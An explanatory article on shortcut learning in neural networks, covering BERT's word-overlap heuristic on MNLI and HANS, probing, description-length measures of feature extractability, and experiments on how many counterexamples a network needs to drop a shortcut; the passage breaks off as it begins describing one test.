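# Shortcut learning and the training evidence needed to override it

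## What shortcut learning is and the question of evidence

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to learn a decision rule that works on most of its training data but differs from the rule its designers intended. Such a network scores well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many scattered failures of this kind under one name. In one of its examples, an image classifier recognises cows on grassland but misses cows elsewhere because it relies on the grass. In another, a network detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and to guess from how common pneumonia was there.

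Other research communities have their own terms for shortcut learning. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list simplicity bias, distributionally robust optimisation and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals. They criticise researchers for mostly citing work from their own community, so anyone who follows only one of these terms will miss much of the relevant work.

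Training data usually contain at least a few examples on which the shortcut fails. How many such examples does a network need before it drops the shortcut and uses the intended rule?

### A model that judged sentences by their words

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Developers build such a system by training a network, which means gradually adjusting its numerical weights so that its outputs on a set of examples move closer to the correct ones. By 2019 the standard method had two stages. In pretraining, the network trains on a very large body of plain text with a task that needs no human labels, such as guessing a missing word. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller labelled set for a specific task.

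McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, fine-tuned BERT, a leading pretrained language model of the time, on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 labelled sentence pairs. The fine-tuned model classified 84% of MNLI's test pairs correctly. Yet such a model predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because every word of the second sentence occurs in the first.

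McCoy and colleagues exposed this habit with HANS, a challenge set, which is a collection of test examples on which a suspected shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. HANS has 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates, and in half of the templates the hypothesis follows from the premise. BERT was almost always right on that half, but on the other half it mostly scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. People also found the pairs somewhat hard. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers erred about equally often on both halves, so difficulty alone does not explain why BERT's errors were almost all on one half.

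The training data explain more of it. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The hypothesis followed from the premise in 2,158 of them, or about 90%, and did not in the other 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a network can fit them by adding a crude rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

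Models newer and larger than BERT still benefit substantially from cues in MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from sentence pairs and gave what remained to eight large language models and a fine-tuned encoder of BERT's type. Every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues, the same systems kept 14–29%. Size made little difference, as two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and the same training data kept 68% and 70% on MNLI. The one model that reasons before answering kept similar shares on both datasets, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items from each.

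To check whether the models had just memorised MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new items that no model could have seen. All eight language models again kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without its cues. They attribute this more to the benchmark than to the models, which seems right. It shows that the cues are enough to answer from, regardless of what a model could do without them.

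### Present in the model, absent from its answers

Researchers had good evidence that BERT encoded at least some information about who did what to whom, so a complete lack of that information probably didn't cause its failure. As a network processes a sentence, its layers compute long lists of numbers that together form its representation of the sentence. A probing classifier is a second, usually small, model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from those numbers, while keeping the original network fixed.

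Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, trained probes of this sort on several pretrained models. For "Mary pushed John", the probe had to label Mary as the pusher and John as the one she pushed, given only the vectors for those words. On core roles like these, probes on the smaller version of BERT reached an F1 score of 93.6 out of 100, a measure that counts both missed and false answers. Probes given only context-free word vectors reached 74.9. Many roles can therefore be guessed from the words themselves, since a judge, for example, is more likely to sentence someone than to be sentenced. But the remaining gap is large, and closing it takes information about the sentence. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, also found that BERT did remarkably well at matching verbs to their subjects, which is hard to do without some way of telling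 subjects from objects.

Distinguishing the lawyer and judge sentences requires that information. If the representation marks the lawyer as the follower in one sentence and as the person followed in the other, the network has enough information to tell their meanings apart. Work in 2019 and 2020 therefore presented a puzzle, because researchers using probes found the better feature inside the model, but on challenge sets the model behaved as if that feature were absent. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a model would prefer the weaker of two features when its representation contains both and the training data justify both.

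In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) set out two rival explanations. BERT's representation may have lacked the necessary syntax, or it may have contained the syntax but MNLI had too few examples to show that it mattered for this task. If the second explanation holds, a small number of examples of one construction should be enough, and the benefit should extend to other constructions.

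They added pairs with subject and object swapped to the MNLI training set. With 101 added pairs, accuracy on the corresponding HANS category reached 53%; with 405, about 0.1% of the training set, it reached 100%. With 1,215, accuracy on all the overlap pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise rose from 28% to 73%. The gain extended to sentence types absent from the added pairs, but accuracy on passive sentences barely improved, reaching only 13%. Most likely, each explanation is true of some constructions, and the unused-syntax explanation is true of more of them.

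Part of the puzzle also comes from expecting too much of a probe. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the original model, so a successful probe shows that the information is available but not whether the model uses it. He describes an experiment in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the network's training task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point, noting that a representation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

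Failing a challenge set is consistent with relying on the suspected shortcut, but a model may also fail for some other reason. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, addressed much of this problem for BERT. They had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove a surface pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences, then measured whether BERT's probability for the associated label fell. The probability fell for nine of the ten patterns they tested. They also used the method to rediscover the word-overlap and negation shortcuts without human hints. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, relied on only six patterns after training on the same data.

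### Four groups of examples

To study shortcut learning in general, Lovering and colleagues reduced it to two features and a yes-or-no label. The target feature determines the correct label. The shortcut feature usually accompanies the correct label in training but does not determine it. Each example falls into one of four groups, depending on which of the two features it has, if any. In the sentence case, the target feature is that the hypothesis follows from the premise, and the shortcut feature is that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

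| Group | Target | Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | The banker near the judge saw the actor. | The banker saw the actor. | follows |
| Neither | no | no | The lawyer followed the judge. | The banker called the artist. | does not follow |
| Shortcut-only | no | yes | The lawyer followed the judge. | The judge followed the lawyer. | does not follow |
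| Target-only | yes | no | The doctor owns a poodle. | The physician has a dog. | follows |

Examples with both features, or with neither, fit the shortcut rule and the intended rule equally well, so no number of them can distinguish the two rules. Counterexamples have only one of the features, and each kind rules out a different mistake. A shortcut-only example contradicts the rule "answer yes whenever the words overlap", but not the stricter rule "answer yes when the hypothesis follows and the words overlap". A network that learns the stricter rule will still reject the example of the physician and her dog. A target-only example rules out the stricter rule but is consistent with a looser one, "answer yes when either feature is present". A training set therefore needs both kinds of counterexample to single out the target feature.

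In practice, training data rarely includes examples that have the correct feature without the shortcut. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, observe that a few syntactic templates can generate any number of sentence pairs with overlapping words and different meanings. A person probably has to write sentences that follow from a premise without reusing its words. Most attempts to correct a shortcut have therefore relied on shortcut-only examples, like the pairs made from templates, and "contrary evidence" in this field usually refers to such examples.

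When a training set has no counterexamples, the two features are confounded, and the data gives no way to tell them apart. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can solve this by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Theirs learned position, and its performance fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have used position as a shortcut.

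When several rules fit the training data equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the network's architecture, its training data, the loss function, and the optimization method. For a model like BERT, the training data includes everything from pretraining, so some features are already much easier to learn than others when fine-tuning begins.

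### The number of counterexamples and their rate

The 90-to-10 split in MNLI covers only the pairs with full overlap, which are rare. The 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule make up about 0.07% of the whole training set, or about 0.03% without the 133 that a negation rule can account for. A network that always followed the overlap rule would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy on these pairs, so training would do very little to correct it.

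The counterexample rate is this share of the whole set, and it can change while the number of counterexamples stays the same. Adding another 400,000 ordinary pairs to MNLI would leave the number at 261 and halve the rate. An experiment with a fixed training set size cannot show which of the two matters, because they rise together.

Some counterexamples are also more effective than others. BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps after training on the 261 counterexamples already in MNLI, but 100% with 405 that Min and colleagues designed to show exactly that contrast. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, roughly 8% of the original set, and BERT then did very well on HANS. The evidence becomes sufficient somewhere between 0.07% and 8%, but McCoy and colleagues left open how many contradicting examples a model needs.

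### The two-factor hypothesis

The answer that Lovering and colleagues proposed is that it depends on the features. One factor is the evidence, which they measure as the rate of shortcut-only examples. The other is how easily the learner can extract the target feature compared with the shortcut. They express a feature's extractability as a description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who has the inputs and the same learner. An easy feature has a low value. The comparison is then a ratio:

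$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{description length of the shortcut}}{\text{description length of the target}}$$

If word overlap took 2,000 bits to extract and the roles of lawyer and judge took 20,000, the ratio would be 0.1. A ratio below 1 means the target feature is harder to extract. Lovering and colleagues predict that the higher the ratio, the less evidence a model needs before it uses the target feature. The threshold rate, which is the lowest tested counterexample rate at which the model reaches near-perfect performance, should therefore fall. If the target feature is easier to extract, the model might even use it after training on confounded data, which contains no counterexamples.

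This account largely resolves the puzzle about BERT. Probes had shown that the better feature was extractable, but what mattered was whether it was as extractable as word overlap, which a network can compute almost directly from its input.

The claim would be false if threshold rates were unrelated to the ratio, or if the difficulty of the target alone predicted them just as well. Jha and colleagues tested a version of the idea on artificial number sequences in 2020, and Lovering and colleagues extended the test to pretrained language models in 2021. Both studies simplify heavily by using one target and one shortcut, whereas real datasets have many shortcuts at once. Lovering and colleagues also concede that their work does not establish a causal link between extractability and use. Establishing one would require making a feature easier or harder to extract and seeing whether the threshold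 changes.

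## How the ease of extracting a feature is measured

To test the two-factor hypothesis, researchers need to quantify how easily a network can extract each feature. Probe accuracy alone is not enough, because it doesn't reflect how much training data the probe needed. For example, one probe might detect word overlap with 99% accuracy after training on 200 examples, while another might need 200,000 examples to detect who followed whom with the same accuracy.

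Accuracy can even rank two tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes for two tasks on ELMo, a pretrained language model from 2018. One task was to predict each word's part of speech. The other was a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so a probe could only memorise the tags word by word. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated this with ten probe designs. Accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly for eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten.

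### Sending labels block by block

This field uses the prequential, or online, version of description length. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) showed that it works well for deep networks. It is based on an imaginary transmission in which a sender has a set of inputs and their labels, and a receiver has only the inputs. Both have the same network, training procedure and random seed. The sender wants to convey the labels in as few bits as possible.

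The network helps because predictable labels are cheap to send. If it gives the correct label a probability of $p$, that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.01 bits at 99%, but 6.6 bits if the network gave the correct label only 1%. The transmission then runs as follows:

1. The sender transmits a first block of labels without using the network. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no feature.
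2. Sender and receiver each train their network on the labels sent so far. They end up with identical networks.
3. The sender encodes the next block using the network's predictions. The cost is the network's loss on those labels, which it has not yet trained on.
4. Both add the new block to their training data, retrain, and repeat until the receiver has every label.

The description length is the sum of these costs:

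$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

Here $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, $\theta_i$ is the network's weights after training on those labels, and $y_j$ is the label of input $x_j$.

In practice, researchers train the network on larger and larger subsets of the data and add up its losses on the block that follows each subset, without sending anything. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time, so one measurement took ten training runs.

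Training a network on all the labels and sending its weights would take far more bits than sending the labels directly. Blier and Ollivier calculate that a million weights at standard precision take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. With the prequential method, the receiver rebuilds the weights by training, and the CIFAR-10 labels took only 27% of the bits they need uncoded.

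The sum approximates the area under a curve that plots the network's loss on new examples against the number of examples it has trained on. Each block adds a rectangle as wide as the block and as high as the loss. If a feature is easy to extract, the loss falls early and the area is small.

The following example, with invented numbers, has two yes-or-no features and 800 labels for each.

| Labels in block | Easy feature, bits per label | Easy feature, total bits | Hard feature, bits per label | Hard feature, total bits |
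|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.4 | 160 |
| **800** | | **118** | | **490** |

If the easy feature is the shortcut and the hard one is the target, relative extractability is 118/490, or 0.24.

### Ratio or difference

Lovering and colleagues also tried subtracting the target's description length from the shortcut's, which gives −372 bits in this example. The ratio and the difference always identify the same feature as easier, since the ratio is below 1 exactly when the difference is below 0, but they can differ on how much easier it is.

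Suppose both networks in the example eventually reach a loss of 0.01 bits per label, and a researcher then adds 100,000 more labels. Each description length grows by 1,000 bits, so the ratio rises from 0.24 to 0.75, although neither feature has become easier or harder to extract. The difference stays at −372. But the difference is also the same for lengths of 100 and 472 bits as for lengths of 100,000 and 100,372, although the target is much harder to extract only in the first case. Lovering and colleagues got similar results with the ratio and the difference.

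The first block also pulls the ratio towards 1, because it adds the same number of bits for every feature. Without it, the ratio in the example would be 18/390, or about 0.05. This effect matters most for very easy features. Lovering and colleagues measured one shortcut on 200,000 labels, with 0.1% of them in the first block, and got a description length of roughly 400 bits. If they sent those first 200 labels uncoded, as the standard method prescribes, about half of that length did not depend on the shortcut.

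### Other measures

Description length uses the whole learning curve. Simpler measures use one point on the curve or are taken from the network before it trains on the task.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it assumes about the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decodability before training | Accuracy of a linear classifier on the network's initial representation | The network will use that representation much as it stands, through a weighted sum |
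| Validation loss | Loss on new examples after training on a fixed amount of data | Differences at that amount of data are the ones that matter |
| Speed of learning | Number of examples or training steps needed to reach a chosen loss | The chosen loss counts as having learned the feature |
| Description length | Total loss on new examples as the training set grows | The network's confidence is reasonable even after very little training |

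Of these measures, linear decodability takes the least compute and is probably the least reliable. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, call the association between linear probes and ease of extraction spurious. A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary between two classes, so when the real boundary is curved, a small nonlinear probe may learn the feature more easily. In their word-level tests on pretrained representations, the best probe was usually nonlinear.

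Untrained networks also keep a lot of information about their input. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above its word vectors with random ones, and a nonlinear probe still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. The two models differed more clearly in description length, which was 294,000 bits for the random model and 192,000 bits for the trained one.

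Validation loss after training on a large dataset can miss differences that appear only with less data. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, superimposed three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and labelled each image by its red digit. They trained one network on the red channel alone and others on red plus one or both of the irrelevant channels. After 100,000 examples, performance on held-out images did not clearly favour any of the three choices of input. But the description length was about 430 bits shorter for the network trained only on red, because the others did worse during roughly the first 2,000 examples. Lovering and colleagues tried the area under the validation loss curve instead of description length, and found similar overall trends but sometimes different results for particular models.

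Speed of learning is a similar measure to description length, particularly when researchers count training examples. The number of training steps also depends on the learning rate and batch size, which have little to do with how much evidence a feature needs. Some researchers use other measures, such as a feature's availability (roughly, how prominent it is in the input) or how much a network's internal activations differ when the feature is present.

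### Codes longer than the labels

A good code should never be much longer than the uncoded labels, but some of the measured codes are. Lovering and colleagues trained small networks to detect features of number sequences, as did Jha and colleagues. Each measurement used 200,000 yes-or-no labels, which would take 200,000 bits to send uncoded. The table gives the description lengths in thousands of bits. Lovering and colleagues measured each feature in two ways, directly and with a substitute comparison explained below.

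| Target feature | Jha and colleagues | Lovering and colleagues, substitute | Lovering and colleagues, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| The sequence begins with a duplicate | 80 | 176 | 194 |
| Adjacent duplicate anywhere | 250 | 242 | 249 |
| First number equals last | 120 | 398 | 607 |

The directly measured description length for the hardest feature is three times the uncoded length of the labels. Lovering and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting on the small early blocks. A network that has memorised a few hundred sequences may be very confident about new ones and still be wrong about half of them. If it always gives its answer a probability of 99%, a label takes 0.01 bits to encode when the answer is right and 6.6 bits when it is wrong, an average of 3.3 bits per label. Giving each of the two possible answers a probability of 50% would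 take only 1 bit per label.

The overfitting must have been severe or long-lasting. The last two blocks contain three quarters of the labels, but even if those labels had taken a full bit each, the first 50,000 would have had to average about 9 bits each for the total to reach 607,000. The very high values therefore reflect overconfidence as well as difficulty. A ratio of 0.001 doesn't mean the target is precisely a thousand times harder, and the ranking of features is more trustworthy than the distances between them.

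Blier and Ollivier met the same problem on CIFAR-10, where the total code length for their best network fell below the uncoded length only after 5,000 images. They reduced the problem by letting the sender switch between models and use a simple one for the early blocks. Bornschein and colleagues used calibration, holding back a tenth of the data at each stage to fit a single number that scales the network's confidence up or down. They describe this as surprisingly effective against overfitting on small datasets.

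### Measuring the target without target-only examples

To measure how easily a network can extract the shortcut, Lovering and colleagues trained one to tell shortcut-only examples from examples with neither feature. The target is absent from both groups, so the network has to detect the shortcut. The same test for the target would need target-only examples, which are often very hard to make in natural language.

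They therefore used a substitute test, in which the network separates examples with both features from examples with only the shortcut. In the sentence case, it would have to distinguish the pair "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and "The banker saw the actor" from the pair "The lawyer followed the judge" and "The judge followed the lawyer". The words overlap in both pairs, so the network can't use overlap to distinguish them. Like the direct test, the substitute holds the shortcut constant, but the shortcut is present in every example instead of absent.

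Both tests are possible on number sequences, where they rank all four features in the same order. For three features, the lengths differ by less than a fifth. For the hardest, the direct length is 53% greater, but that difference is small compared with the several-hundredfold gap between the easiest feature and the others. This is decent support for the substitute, although it comes from just four artificial features.

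Holding the shortcut constant is difficult in real language because some shortcuts help determine the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish these from shortcuts that are irrelevant to the label, such as a film director's name when the label is whether a review is positive. The word "not" may decide whether two sentences contradict each other, even though it is never enough by itself. Word overlap also helps determine the label, since replacing a shared word usually changes whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

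Examples that keep such a shortcut but have a different label must differ in some other way, and results depend on what that difference is. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa on MNLI and tested it on pairs with high overlap whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. It scored 94% on such pairs from MNLI but 56% on those from HANS, which use constructions rare in MNLI. A description length measured on one kind of shortcut-only example may therefore be a poor guide to another kind.

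### Dependence on the learner and the amount of data

How easily a feature can be extracted depends on both the feature and the learner. In the stars-and-moons example, an ordinary network can easily use position, but a convolutional one can't use it at all. Smaller differences between learners may matter too. The two number-sequence studies used nearly identical networks but ranked the two hardest features in opposite orders. Jha and colleagues found an adjacent duplicate hardest to extract, while Lovering and colleagues found a match between the first and last numbers hardest. The substitute comparison doesn't explain this reversal, because the direct comparison gives the same order. The networks used different activation functions in one layer, and the studies may also have differed in their examples or in how badly the networks overfitted.

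Immer and colleagues treat this dependence as the point of probing. In their view, probing should measure inductive bias, meaning how well a representation and a probe together suit a task. Their measure is the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that the pair assigns to all the labels before training on any of them. Its logarithm splits into one term per label:

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\, x)$$

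The negative of this quantity is the prequential description length when each block contains one label and the learner averages over all possible weights instead of choosing one set.

They also compare each representation using the probe that suits it best, and find that fastText, a set of word vectors that ignores context, has a better inductive bias than BERT for recognising tense. There is less need to search for the best probe when predicting shortcuts, because the learner of interest is the network that will be fine-tuned. It therefore makes sense to measure with that network and its usual training procedure. Lovering and colleagues did this, allowing all the weights to change, whereas Voita and Titov kept the original network fixed and trained only a probe.

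The amount of data can also change the ranking. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) compared ELMo's layers on parts of speech. With 461 labels, the lowest layer had the shortest description length, at about 1,280 bits compared with 1,460 for the middle layer. With 474,838 labels, it had the longest, at about 133,000 bits compared with 76,000 for the middle layer. The lowest layer let the probe learn quickly at first but limited how much it could eventually learn.

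Whitney and colleagues propose choosing an acceptable loss in advance and counting only the loss above it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) similarly subtracts the loss of the final trained network. In the invented example with 100,000 extra labels, this leaves 110 bits for the easy feature and 482 for the hard one. The ratio is 0.23, and further labels at the same loss don't change it.

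### Is the prediction circular?

Description length measures how quickly a network learns a feature, and the two-factor hypothesis uses it to predict which feature the network will learn. This can sound circular.

Researchers measure how easily a network learns each feature using data in which only that feature varies with the label. They then use these measurements to predict which feature the network will rely on when both are present and usually agree. The separate learning curves don't show what the network will do in that case. It might learn both features and combine them, or it might switch to the slower one after learning it, since that one fits the data better. Most of the pretrained models that Lovering and colleagues tested could learn the target feature well in isolation, so when they fail to use it alongside a shortcut, the reason isn't simply that they can't learn it.

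Marty and colleagues similarly separate measurement from prediction. In their images, a digit's shape, its colour and a watermark all carry information about the label. To measure one feature, they shuffle the others so that only that one is informative. They then use these measurements, and a theory of learning as two-part compression, to make testable predictions of how much data a network trained on the unshuffled images needs before it switches features.

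The objection applies more strongly to the substitute comparison, because telling examples with both features from shortcut-only examples is also part of the fine-tuning task, where the first group is labeled "yes" and the second "no". If a network needs many examples to learn this distinction in isolation, it will probably need many during fine-tuning too, whatever the shortcut is. A correlation between the threshold rate and the target's description length alone would therefore be weak evidence for the hypothesis. The shortcut's description length is a better test because it comes from separating shortcut-only examples from those with neither feature, and both groups are labeled "no" in fine-tuning. If adding it improves the prediction of the threshold rate, the improvement can't come from measuring the same task twice.

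## Experiments on number sequences

Researchers can rarely vary one feature of real text and hold everything else fixed. Jha and colleagues (2020) and Lovering and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using almost the same task, built from meaningless sequences of numbers.

Each input is a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the network has to answer yes or no. The network is a small LSTM, which reads the sequence one number at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. It starts from random weights, without any pretraining. The shortcut feature is always that the number 2 occurs somewhere in the sequence. The target feature is one of four:

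- the number 1 occurs somewhere
- the sequence begins with a duplicate
- two adjacent numbers are equal, anywhere in the sequence
- the first number equals the last

The first target is about as easy as the shortcut, because the network only has to recognise one particular number. For the other three, it has to compare two numbers, whatever they are, and these targets have description lengths hundreds of times greater.

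### Reading the rule from four accuracies

Both studies test each trained network separately on four kinds of examples: those with both features, neither feature, only the shortcut, and only the target. The four accuracies together usually show which rule the network has learned, which a single overall accuracy would not. The table illustrates this for the target "begins with a duplicate", with sequences shortened to four numbers.

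| The network answers yes when | Both: 5 5 11 2 (yes) | Neither: 8 5 11 7 (no) | Shortcut-only: 8 5 11 2 (no) | Target-only: 5 5 11 7 (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 2 occurs | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| a 2 occurs and the sequence begins with a duplicate | right | right | right | wrong |
| either is true | right | right | wrong | right |
| the sequence begins with a duplicate | right | right | right | right |
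| never | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| always | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Real networks rarely follow one of these rules exactly, so their accuracies fall in between. But how the four accuracies change with the training data still shows which rule a network is moving towards.

Under the shortcut rule, a network answers yes if the sequence contains a 2 and no if it doesn't. Each kind of counterexample contradicts only one half of this rule, so a network can drop one half and keep the other.

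### What each kind of counterexample does

Jha and colleagues started with 200,000 examples, half with both features and half with neither. To these they added between zero and 100,000 counterexamples of each kind, and trained 1,191 networks in all. They then fitted a linear regression for each of the four accuracies, with these coefficients:

| Added to the training data | Shortcut-only accuracy | Target-only accuracy | Accuracy with both | Accuracy with neither |
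|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-only examples | 0.37 | 0.03 | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| Target-only examples | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.28 | −0.72 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations, and the number of examples is on a logarithmic scale, where one standard deviation is roughly a thirtyfold increase. A thirtyfold increase in shortcut-only examples is therefore associated with a gain of 0.37 standard deviations in accuracy on that group. For target-only accuracy, the gain is 0.03, the only coefficient in the table that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The network learns from shortcut-only examples that a 2 is not enough to answer yes, but it learns little from them about answering yes when there is a duplicate.

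The two largest negative values reflect lower accuracy on ordinary examples. Shortcut-only examples pair a 2 with the answer no, and as Jha and colleagues added more of them, accuracy fell on examples that contain a 2 but whose correct answer is yes. Target-only examples pair the absence of a 2 with the answer yes, and adding them lowered accuracy on examples with neither feature. In both cases, the network changed its answers for sequences that resemble the counterexamples only in whether they contain a 2.

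A second regression estimates these effects for each target separately. With the easy target, more counterexamples made little difference, probably because accuracy was already close to its maximum. For the three harder targets, shortcut-only examples had a coefficient of about 0.5 on shortcut-only accuracy and between −0.10 and 0.14 on target-only accuracy. Target-only examples had coefficients of 0.6 to 0.7 on target-only accuracy. Their coefficient on shortcut-only accuracy fell as the target got harder, from 0.06 for a duplicate at the start to −0.32 for an adjacent duplicate anywhere. So with a hard target, a network that trains on many target-only examples tends to learn the target but keep the shortcut as well, answering "yes" when either is present.

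The 0.03 probably understates the effect of shortcut-only examples. The regression controls for several properties of the training set, including the share of "no" labels and how often a 2 goes with a yes. Shortcut-only examples change both in directions that the regression associates with higher target-only accuracy, so the coefficients on those controls may include part of their effect. The accuracy curves support the main finding without these controls. For the two hardest targets, the networks eventually became perfect on the other three groups but never reached high accuracy on target-only examples, the pattern expected of a network that answers yes only when both features are present.

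### Worse before better

As the number of counterexamples increased, accuracy often followed a U-shape, falling on some groups before recovering. Jha and colleagues distinguish two phases.

In the first phase, while counterexamples make up less than about 1% of the data, the network replaces the rule "a 2 means yes" with another that still depends on the 2. If the added examples are all shortcut-only, the network answers no to more sequences that contain a 2, so its accuracy on shortcut-only examples rises. But its accuracy on examples with both features falls, which would not happen if it had learned to detect the target. A test on shortcut-only examples alone would show clear progress and miss this drop.

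In the second phase, accuracy on examples with both features recovers, and shortcut-only accuracy stays high. Both groups contain a 2, so the network can only be right on both by using the target, and this is the first good evidence that it has begun to do so.

The first phase is slightly surprising. With 100,000 examples that have both features and 2,000 that have only the shortcut, a 2 still goes with a yes 98% of the time, so a network that detected nothing else would do best to keep answering yes. Jha and colleagues suggest that networks at this stage pick up other regularities that work in training but not in testing, such as particular pairs of adjacent numbers. A network might memorise that "3 3" and "40 40" go with yes, and then treat a sequence with an unfamiliar duplicate as though it had none. It would then get shortcut-only examples right and new examples with both features wrong,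 which matches the observed pattern. Jha and colleagues did not look inside the networks to check this hypothesis.

The effect of each kind of counterexample also depends on how many of the other kind the training set contains. For adjacent duplicates, when the training set had zero or ten target-only examples, no number of shortcut-only examples improved target-only accuracy. Likewise, with almost no shortcut-only examples, adding target-only examples did not improve shortcut-only accuracy. When target-only examples made up about 1% of the data, adding shortcut-only examples sometimes reduced target-only accuracy. The U-shape was most pronounced when the added examples were all shortcut-only and the target was hard to extract, which is the usual situation when researchers try to correct real datasets.

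### Number or rate

The October 2020 paper is a heavily revised version of an April paper, *When does data augmentation help generalization in NLP?* (Jha and colleagues, 2020). The April version used sequences of five numbers and included a fifth target, that the first number occurs again later in the sequence. It also has some experiments relevant to how much evidence is enough.

In the main experiment, half the counterexamples contained only the shortcut and half only the target. When the target was the number 1, a small number of counterexamples brought errors close to zero. The same number had almost no effect for the two hardest targets. For the harder targets, errors reached zero only when counterexamples made up about a third of the training set. So a network can come to rely fully on a hard target if it sees enough counterexamples of both kinds, but they must make up a far larger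 share of the training set than the 0.07% that MNLI has for word overlap.

Another experiment separated the number of counterexamples from their rate by keeping the number fixed while the training set grew from 100,000 to 10 million examples. For most features and sizes, errors stayed about the same, so the added ordinary examples did not make the counterexamples less effective. There were exceptions at 10 million examples, and the counterexamples lost more of their effect for harder features than for easier ones. If the general result carried over to MNLI, adding 400,000 ordinary pairs would do little to weaken the effect of its few counterexamples.

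This evidence is suggestive at best, because the dataset-size experiment required so much computing that it used fewer repeated runs than the others. The October paper used a fixed starting set, so it doesn't settle the question. But the April version does rule out one simpler explanation, that the gains came from having more data. Adding ordinary examples alone had no benefit, and replacing ordinary examples with counterexamples worked about as well as adding counterexamples.

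The April version also tested several shortcuts at once. Each target-only training example was guaranteed to lack one of the shortcuts but could contain any of the others. Networks still learned that no shortcut was enough for a yes, and their errors on shortcut-only examples fell almost to zero. Their errors on examples with the target and no shortcuts were substantially higher, and rose with the number of shortcuts in the experiment. When the target-only training examples were free of every shortcut, the extra shortcuts made no difference. Natural text is much closer to the first case, since a writer who avoids word overlap may well introduce some other cue.

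### Testing the two-factor hypothesis

Lovering and colleagues varied only the share of shortcut-only examples, which replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of a training set fixed at 200,000 examples. No training set contained a target-only example, but the tests had 1,000 examples from each of the four groups.

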